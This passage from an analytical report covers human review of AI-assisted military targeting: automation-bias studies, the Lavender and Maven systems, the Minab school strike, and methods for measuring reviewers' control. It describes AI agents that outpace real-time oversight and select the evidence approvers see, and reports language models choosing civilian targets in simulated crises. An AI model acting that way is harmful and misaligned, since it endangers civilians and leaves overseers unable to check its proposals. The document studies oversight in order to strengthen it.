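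The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Everyone received advice, so some might have changed because they were asked a second time. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Even so, replacing the machine with a human adviser would not necessarily make the approver's judgement more independent.

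### Whether training and experience help

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. The West Point result is a reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of training, but the study compared two groups that differed in many ways. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI errors and then give everyone the same task.

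Skill at the task itself may matter more than knowledge of AI. In the nine-country experiment, participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a person who is usually wrong has more to gain from advice.

Experience can also make people too dismissive of algorithmic advice. In a 2019 study, Logg and colleagues found that professionals who forecast regularly relied on such advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result (abstract reproduced in Collins, *Algorithm aversion*). Training that only warns people about machine error could therefore have the same effect. The Patriot crews had the opposite problem because the Army had trained them to trust the system.

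The harm from under-trust depends on what the machine recommends. The Israeli participants' distrust led them to approve fewer strikes, which in those scenarios would have spared civilians. But civilians could die if an operator distrusted a correct warning that they were present, and the people an air defence crew was protecting could die if the crew distrusted a correct missile alert. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example of fatal aversion, writing that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but Aegis could not distinguish civilian from military aircraft.

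### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

The rates in these experiments are poor estimates of what happens in war. Participants were not tired or in danger, and no commander was waiting for more targets. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong half the time, and a military would probably not keep using such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct proposals may therefore be worse at catching a wrong one than the cadets were.

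In the aircraft and drone tasks, people also gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas a reviewer using software like Maven usually starts from the proposal and may never form an independent view. These experiments may well understate the problem as a result. They also tested only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal to someone watching an air defence screen or relying on software to mark protected buildings.

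The robot in the drone experiment chose from scripted remarks, whereas a language model can argue for its proposal and answer objections. These tasks could not show how people respond to a system that does so. A model's advice may also be unlawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three chose some civilian targets. Those models are now old, but a reviewer still needs to be able to recognise and reject an unlawful proposal.

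Even personnel with no automation bias could approve bad targets. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who followed such a procedure would be obeying the organisation, so an experiment on individual judgement would not detect the problem.

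## Approving targets that a machine has proposed

Before a proposed target reaches a reviewer, the software and the people who configured it have determined what counts as a possible target, how much evidence is enough and which cases come first. The reviewer may be free to refuse any target on the list but have no say in how the list was made.

### How software narrows the choice

A program that looks for fighters among the residents of a territory can search only the data that somebody has collected. If the data comes from phones, the program will miss a fighter who never uses one. It also needs a definition of a match, which a machine-learning program takes from its training examples. If analysts include police officers among the known fighters in those examples, the program will identify more police officers as fighters.

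The program then gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a person becomes a possible target. The invented figures below show how much this threshold can matter in a population of 2.3 million that includes 40,000 fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Other people marked | Share of marked people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24,000 (60%) | 1,130 (0.05%) | 4.5% |
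| Middle | 32,000 (80%) | 4,520 (0.2%) | 12.4% |
| Low | 36,000 (90%) | 22,600 (1%) | 38.6% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 4,000 fighters and about 18,000 other people. Errors grow this fast because the other people outnumber the fighters by 56 to one, so even 1 per cent of them is a large group. The chance that a file was wrong would triple, but the reviewer might not notice because each file would still show a name and some suspicious behaviour. Sylvia (2025) warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate", even if a person approves each strike.

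Ranking matters when there are more targets than anyone has time to consider. A list sorted by military importance puts different targets at the top than a list sorted by strength of evidence or by risk to civilians. If a commander has time for only fifty targets, the sorting rule determines which fifty the commander considers.

Omissions are the hardest problem for a reviewer to notice. A clinic may be missing from a file because nobody entered it in the database, or because the program searched a different database. A careful reviewer can question a doubtful detail in the file, but has to check other sources to discover a missing one.

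Refusing a target does not change how the machine selects the others. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which first revealed the targeting system of that name, an Israeli intelligence officer said that if someone called off an attack, staff moved on to the next target: "You have another 36,000 waiting." A refusal could save everyone in one house, but whoever set the threshold for selecting targets had far more influence over the campaign than the person reviewing them.

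### Lavender

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, based its account on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

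In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer built a separate case against each one. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

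The Washington Post later reported that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone number or address. Changes of number or address are weak evidence in a war, because people flee their homes and hand their phones to relatives. The Post also described language software that could not tell whether "batikh", the Arabic word for watermelon, meant the fruit or a bomb, which Hamas members sometimes used it to mean.

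At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why people had been marked or examining the raw intelligence. One senior officer, whom +972 calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

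In those 20 seconds B. checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. Since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking the target's sex could not catch these errors, however carefully the operator did it.

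Lack of time does not fully explain such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the army's target centre early in the war, so the longer reviews would have taken each of them 41 hours, or roughly one working week. They had other work, including targets that Habsora, also called the Gospel, had found among Gaza's buildings, so in practice the reviews would have taken longer. Still, the army could have spent much more than 20 seconds on each person. Another officer gave +972 a different reason, that a junior militant did not merit the manpower.

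With a sample of 300, the 90 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 of the 37,000 people could have been wrongly marked. The larger problem is that the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, rather than for membership of its military wing. One source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's internal security ministry.

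B. also said that on days when targets ran short, the army "attacked at a lower threshold" because commanders were shouting for more. Lavender then began to propose civil defence staff and police officers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one, as the invented figures above illustrate, so the true rate on those days was probably higher than 10 per cent.

### The Israeli military's reply

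The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

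A longer explanation by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes several layers of approval. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. Nobody may rely on Lavender or Habsora alone, "regardless of how accurate they are". If staff followed these rules, the software would have influenced the search for targets but not determined which ones were struck.

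The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a lecture by one of its officers. In 2023 the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at Tel Aviv University about software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. +972 quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He stressed, as the IDF did in its statement, that people made the final decisions.

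The officers described what people did, while most of the IDF's reply concerns what the rules require. The two accounts contradict each other because the officers said that the army itself had authorised the shortcut. If staff had simply broken the rules, both accounts could be accurate.

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, and their accounts support much of what the officers said. Three of them described Lavender's scores. Two said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues had sometimes attacked people with no confirmation. However, the Post found that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere.

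According to the Post's sources, an analyst could open a recommendation and see the information behind it, but the reports that went to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to examine machine-made findings more closely could not have identified them.

All of these sources were anonymous, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, and some may have spoken to both outlets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Two investigations support the claim that the army weakened its checks, but the more precise figures, such as the 37,000 people and the 90 per cent accuracy, depend on +972's sources.

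### What commanders permitted

Even if Lavender worked as its critics describe, it did not set the number of bystanders the army was allowed to kill. The table breaks down the process as +972's sources described it.

| Step | The software's part | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Finding suspects | Scored nearly every resident | Which examples to train it on, and what score made someone a target |
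| Locating them | A tracking program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a suspect came home | To attack junior suspects in their family homes |
| Counting civilians | Estimated how many people were in the house | To trust the estimate without watching the house |
| Limiting civilian deaths | None reported | To accept up to 15 or 20 for a junior suspect in the first weeks, and more than 100 for some senior commanders |
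| Choosing a weapon | None reported | To use unguided bombs on junior suspects |
| Checking the result | None reported | To stop checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects |

Suppose the army bombs 1,000 houses, each containing 15 civilians and one man marked by Lavender, and everyone inside dies. If all the marked men are fighters, the strikes kill 1,000 fighters and 15,000 civilians. If one in ten is not a fighter, they kill 900 fighters and 15,100 civilians. Lavender's errors therefore raise the civilian death toll by less than 1 per cent, and nearly all of the toll comes from the limit that commanders set on civilian deaths per strike. The errors still matter, because 100 of the strikes each kill 16 civilians and no fighters.

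This is a worst case, since many houses would have held fewer people. B. also said that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. But the worst case shows why a more accurate Lavender would not have made the campaign much less deadly. The software mainly increased the campaign's scale, since the army could not have found thousands of junior suspects to bomb without it.

The estimate of how many civilians were in a house could also be wrong. According to the officers, the program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted a house of ten as a house of five. But if half the houses were empty and the other half full, a house of ten held either no one or ten people. With a limit of five civilians, a commander could approve every house on the street,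 including the full ones. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and "inexact approximations".

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, from August 2025, describes a military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active fighters. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so if that count included all 8,900, about 83 per cent of the dead were not on the army's list. Both totals are probably too low, so the true share is uncertain. The IDF did not dispute the findings in its first reply, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect.

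These figures do not measure Lavender's accuracy, because the deaths include people killed in ground fighting and people who lived next door to a correctly identified target. But they do make it harder to believe the IDF's statement to the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", although in principle the toll could have been even higher without the tools.

### Maven in the war on Iran

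According to CSIS, the US military's Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but left the project the following year. The war on Iran has been the system's largest test. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

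The first day's strikes averaged one every 86 seconds, but this average does not measure how long anyone took to approve a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets, such as bases, which analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers have examined. Much of the review could therefore have taken place years before the war. Early review relieves the pressure on the day but creates another risk, that a target may change after someone has approved it.

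It is unclear how many of the targets AI proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, which scanned and summarised documents, while Maven itself could suggest targets and help rank them. Neither report shows that the 1,000 suggested targets were the ones hit in the 1,000 strikes, so the matching figures do not establish that AI chose every target.

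Maven's ability to recognise objects is also hard to judge from outside. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The software has probably improved since then.

Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, made the broader criticism that the software produces as many valuable targets as possible but does not assess whether striking more of them will win the war. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A commander could carefully review every target Maven proposes without ever considering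 whether to stop.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170, mostly students. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). The military opened a formal investigation. Before the war, the Pentagon had sharply cut back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

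Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had compiled the target list, though many people had immediately suspected AI. The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images showed that it had gained new walls and a separate entrance. Analysts either missed these changes or failed to record them. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images if anything seemed odd. It is unclear whether anyone did so.

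The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives a similar explanation. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note. Investigators found that others had missed the note and that the military's systems did not share data.

Bloomberg, however, reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts may be right. Analysts could have put the compound on the list years earlier, and Maven could then have picked it and ranked it for attack. If so, people supplied the false information, and software passed it on to the approver without a warning that it was out of date.

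No published official finding establishes what part AI played. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command had held it since. The military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN story summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

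David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human decision establishes only formal control. It is still unknown whether Maven proposed the school, whether anyone compared recent images of it, and what the person who approved the strike saw or how long they looked.

### The case for these systems

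If people working from an old list caused the Minab strike, better software might have prevented it. Albergotti points out that a program can compare thousands of satellite images and search public records far faster than an analyst, and that the school even appeared in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for giving reviewers software that looks for reasons not to attack, such as a new playground or a clinic's website, but a weaker one for software that proposes more targets, although the same technology can do both.

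Such tools can also save a lot of time. A former Israeli officer told the Post that software searching satellite photographs for signs of buried rockets did a week's work in 30 minutes. The Israeli army used much of the time saved to find more targets, though analysts could have spent it checking the results. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 a day, which is 730 times as many.

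The effect on civilians depends on both the error rate and the number of strikes. An army that strikes 100 targets and is wrong about 10 per cent of them makes ten mistaken attacks. If software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets, the army makes 50. Supporters, including Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who spoke to the Post, reply that a faster campaign ends sooner and kills fewer people overall. That could be true of some wars, but the Gaza war was already 14 months old when he spoke, and the fast start in Iran did not bring a quick end either.

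Another argument for using the machine is that software does not get tired or want revenge. B., who criticised the reviews, still trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But the commanders who lowered the threshold and raised the limit on civilian deaths had lived through the same attack, and the machine applied the settings they chose. B. also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which could mean fewer rash decisions or fewer doubts.

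Shared data systems would have helped with the failure that investigators found in Minab. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an IDF technology unit, says in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now works from the same data. An analyst's warning would then reach whoever needed it, but so would an analyst's mistake, and a pilot who saw the same wrong label as headquarters could easily take it for confirmation.

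### AI agents

Lavender scored people and Maven makes suggestions, but an AI agent can carry out a series of steps by itself. It might detect a vehicle in drone footage, search phone records to see who was nearby, have another program estimate the number of civilians, and write the file that the approver reads. Albergotti reported in March 2026 that Palantir, the company behind Maven, expected language models to do more of the operational planning and possibly make targeting decisions.

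Critics of military AI argued in 2026 that agents like this defeat real-time oversight, because an agent can process thousands of data streams at once and nobody can follow what it does with them as it happens. They are clearly right that nobody can follow it. A person who looked at 2,000 streams for one second each would need 33 minutes, and by the end what they saw in the first stream would be half an hour out of date.

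A person may still be able to oversee the result, because reviewing one target requires the evidence about that target, not all 2,000 streams. Similarly, a judge can throw out a weak case without having followed the police investigation in real time. But a judge also hears from a defence lawyer, whose job includes finding what the police left out. The approver of a strike may have only the file, and the agent that proposed the target also chose what went into it.

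A proposed target is harder to check when it results from a long chain of steps. If an agent takes five steps and has an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right only about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). A reviewer who checks only the last step, however carefully, will miss an error in the first, such as a phone attributed to the wrong man.

Armed forces could assign a second agent to argue against each target, but it would be of little use unless it searched different data from the first. If both agents rely on a database that lists a school as a barracks, the second will find nothing to object to.

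## Measuring and improving an operator's control

An armed force can easily count how many proposed targets its reviewers approve, but the count is weak evidence of whether they would notice a wrong one. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 900 valid and 100 wrong, and three people each review the whole list. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B refuses 5 per cent of the targets at random. Reviewer C studies the files and refuses 60 of the wrong targets, but also 45 valid ones.

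| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Valid targets lost | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 95% | 95 | 45 | 10% |
| C | 89.5% | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |

B and C lose the same number of valid targets, but C prevents 60 wrong strikes and B prevents only five. B's refusals slightly reduce the number of strikes without making the campaign more accurate. C's approval rate does not prove skill, because someone who refused 105 targets at random would have the same rate and still approve about 90 wrong strikes.

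*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software development, proposes comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often the machine is wrong. An operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not really reviewing, so this comparison would expose operator A. It would not expose a reviewer who refused targets at random. If the machine were wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reviewer who refused 10 per cent of targets at random would match its error rate but still approve about 90 of every 100 wrong targets.

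### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory separates two things that a simple accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before acting. The cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS describes two people with equally good memories for faces. One scores 84 per cent on a test and the other 74 per cent, only because the second needs less evidence to call a face familiar. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using the theory to study how well people catch AI errors.

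For someone reviewing targets, a hit means refusing a wrong target and a false alarm means refusing a valid one. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Reviewer C has a hit rate of 60/100 = 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 45/900 = 0.05, so *d′* = 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Reviewer B has a rate of 0.05 for both, so *d′* = 0.

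The formula does not work for Reviewer A because *z* is infinite for a rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. This gives A a *d′* of about 0.7, although A did nothing. The score is above zero only because the list contains fewer wrong targets than valid ones, so an auditor should also look at the raw counts.

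Someone with C's sensitivity could also be more cautious, refusing 83 of the wrong targets and 154 of the valid ones. Wrong strikes would fall from 40 to 17. Whether this is better depends on how bad each mistake is. A reviewer should refuse a target when the evidence is at least *k* times as likely to come from a wrong target as from a valid one, where

*k* = (valid targets / wrong targets) × (cost of losing a valid target / cost of a wrong strike)

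The first ratio here is 9, so C's level of caution is best if a wrong strike is about 2.4 times as bad as losing a valid target, and the stricter level is best if it is nine times as bad. Most people would probably choose a much higher ratio for a strike on a family home. C may be good at spotting errors but still not cautious enough, which is a matter for whoever sets the rules as well as trainers.

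These calculations assume that the evidence for wrong and valid targets follows two bell curves of equal width. Real evidence often doesn't, so the exact scores matter less than the large difference between B and C.

### Planting errors

To calculate sensitivity, evaluators must know which recommendations were wrong, and one way to know is to plant wrong ones. Many airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they miss too many of these planted threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of them. A similar test for target reviewers might include a file that wrongly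 identifies a school as a barracks.

The airport score counts only the threats a screener catches, so a screener who stopped every bag would get 100 per cent. A test for target reviewers would also need files on targets known to be valid, to show how many the reviewers refuse.

Planted errors also have to look real, because reviewers who can recognise them may learn to spot the planted files instead of real mistakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the airport's images, and estimated that 34 per cent of planted threats had visible flaws or appeared in unrealistic places, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common with loose items in trays (65 per cent) than with bags (8 per cent).

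A fair test also needs many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 has caught 60 per cent, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. During a real campaign, staff would have to make sure that nobody could strike a planted target. Running the test on a separate training system would be safer, but the reviewers would know they were being tested and might take more care than usual.

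### Using records of reviewers' work

Time per decision is easy to measure, and very short reviews are a clear warning sign, but longer reviews are not necessarily better. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those given a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds. The two groups were about equally accurate.

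A log could record which photographs and reports a reviewer opened before approving a target. If the reviewer opened nothing, the approval was probably a formality. But a reviewer can open a photograph without noticing the playground in it, or open every document in a file that omits the clinic next door. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a warning sign is available in time from whether the person overseeing the system can detect it.

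Reviewers could also record their reasons. Small Wars Journal proposes a "comprehension test", in which an operator must be able to explain why the software recommended a target and what the software cannot do, such as tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement required reasons, approving would take less work. Even with this rule, reviewers might paste the same sentence into every file or ask a language model to write it.

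How often commanders uphold refusals indicates whether reviewers have any power. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that give only the appearance of control, and recommends checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If a commander overrules nine refusals in ten, either the reviewers have little power or they are refusing targets they should approve. If the commander upholds every refusal, the reviewers may be excellent, or they may have learned to refuse only when the commander will agree.

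### When nobody knows the right answer

In a real war, nobody has a complete list of which targets were wrong. Investigators may eventually establish that a building was a school, but armies do not check every house they bomb, and they have even less reason to investigate a target they refused to attack. Without knowing how many refused targets were valid, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate, which is how often operators refuse valid targets.

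An independent panel could re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, with more time and other sources of information. This would catch some mistakes, but some legal judgements, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, have no answer that the panel could look up.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box even if its oversight is ineffective. Experiments provide better evidence, but they are expensive, and their results may not apply in other settings. As one compromise, they suggest using experiments when a checklist does not give a clear enough answer.

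TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works with the defence ministry and NATO, has tried to measure human control in the laboratory. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had 21 people without medical training play a doctor allocating scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. They worked alone, took advice from an AI, divided the patients with an AI, or had an AI decide every case according to instructions and values set beforehand. A medical expert had judged in advance which decisions followed the guidelines.

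The teams followed the guidelines most often when the person and the AI divided the patients. Participants did not report significantly different levels of control across the four arrangements, so asking operators whether they feel in control may be a poor way to test whether they are. But the experiment had only 21 participants and could have missed a real difference.

The expert's answers were also imperfect, because the expert had judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. Participants may have deliberately broken the guidelines for one patient to save a bed for someone sicker, which the scoring would have counted as a mistake. When the person and the AI divided the patients, the AI made some of the good decisions, so the score did not measure the person's contribution alone.

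*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* reports a related triage experiment in which participants took advice from a deliberately biased AI and failed to correct for the bias. This kind of test is more useful because the researchers knew what the error was and could see whether people corrected for it.

NATO researchers have tried to build such tests into the process of buying a system. Boardman and McNeish explain how the researchers turned their six dimensions of control into draft requirements. One would require a system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and act. Each project would replace "sufficient" with something measurable and test it with users. For example, a buyer might require operators to catch 80 of 100 planted errors with five minutes for each file. Air defence and target planning need different numbers,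 so it makes sense to let each project set its own, but this also lets a buyer choose numbers that the system already meets.

### Training on known failures

Software that makes fewer mistakes can make a reviewer's job harder, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do, largely because they become less willing to say that a target is there.

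Showing people more errors can help them catch rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials in which Ts were much more common and told participants the answer after each one. Participants found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials, without a significant increase in false alarms.

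Later experiments suggested that this worked by making targets seem more common rather than through the feedback, and that it mainly helped people find targets similar to the planted ones. If the same is true of target review, practice at spotting phones attributed to the wrong man would do little to help someone notice a school labelled as a barracks. Trainers would need to use many kinds of error and add new ones as investigators discover them.

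People can also learn what normal cases look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports better sensitivity after training with no threats to look for. Such training might help with errors trainers have not anticipated, but the study involved only 60 people searching bags.

### Asking for a judgement first

Some designers want reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Benk and Miller's experiment gives some support to this idea. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. These participants needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, even when the recommendations came with explanations, and people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible.

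Participants who had tools to explore the evidence but saw no recommendation kept a criterion close to that of people without AI. However, the benefit of withholding the recommendation is uncertain. The criterion shifted by 0.19 with a plain recommendation and by 0.09 without one, a difference that could be due to chance given a standard error of about 0.06. The shift changed the kinds of mistakes people made but not their overall accuracy. If a targeting program had the same effect, reviewers would mistake more civilians for fighters and overlook fewer fighters.

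People who make a judgement first may still abandon it. Participants in the simulated drone war judged first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. But recording the first answer would let an armed force see such reversals and find out whether they usually corrected mistakes or caused them.

A reviewer who receives a file from a targeting program already knows that the software flagged it. Mixing in unflagged files would make the reviewer's first judgement more independent, but it would also take time. If reviews took 68 per cent longer, as decisions without a recommendation did in Benk and Miller's experiment, the same staff could review only about 600 targets in the time they now spend on 1,000.

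### Slowing down and adding reviewers

A cap on the number of targets per shift can prevent the shortest reviews, as the earlier workload figures showed. But Becker and colleagues point out that people still missed rare targets when they were made to wait before answering.

Sometimes a threat will arrive before a longer review could be finished. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that when there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, the action should fall under limits set in advance instead of waiting for approval. This approach suits defences against incoming shells better than strikes on houses, because those strikes can usually wait.

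A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed. If two people as good as Reviewer C worked independently and both had to approve each target, wrong strikes would fall from 40 to 16, while valid targets lost would rise from 45 to about 88. But if C approved the 40 wrong strikes because the files contained false information, a second person reading the same files would probably approve them too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double-checking in visual search as mixed. One study found that it reduced misses of rare targets, and another found that it did not.

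*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a cheaper arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides only when they disagree. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right in

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.93

of cases. That is better than the AI alone, and the second person has to look at only 26 per cent of the cases. Independence is again the weak point, since an armed force may feed the same intelligence to the software and both reviewers.

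### Limits on place, time and type of target

Commanders can also reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 recommended targets are private homes, including 60 of the 100 wrong targets. Excluding homes would leave 40 wrong targets, as many as Reviewer C would let through from the full list, but would also remove 140 valid ones. If C then reviewed the remaining 800 with the same skill, 16 wrong strikes would go ahead.

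Limits matter even more when nobody can review individual targets. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five ways to organise control and what each requires of people. A single operator steering a small drone needs good situational awareness. The crew of a Reaper can divide this work but must then share what they know. People who give a machine precise instructions in advance must foresee the situations it will meet, and people who give it only a goal must also predict how it will pursue that goal. In the fifth arrangement, which van Diggelen and colleagues considered not yet feasible, people and machines work together much as a human team would.

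They illustrate the problem of foresight with a drone that photographs a village and has instructions to avoid flying over sacred buildings, but none for a funeral procession. They consider the original Harpy controllable because it searches for at most two hours, looks for a specific radar signature and is not meant for cities. By that reasoning, the nine-hour Harpy NG is harder to control.

TNO's triage experiment is a reason to be careful with advance instructions. When the AI decided every case by itself, teams followed the guidelines less often than in the other two arrangements with an AI, and not significantly more often than people working alone. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* also found that human control was higher when the AI was less autonomous, in a firefighting simulation with 72 participants. Both tasks involved varied moral choices, so the results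 are more relevant to attacks on people than to a gun that shoots only at shells.

### Protecting people who refuse

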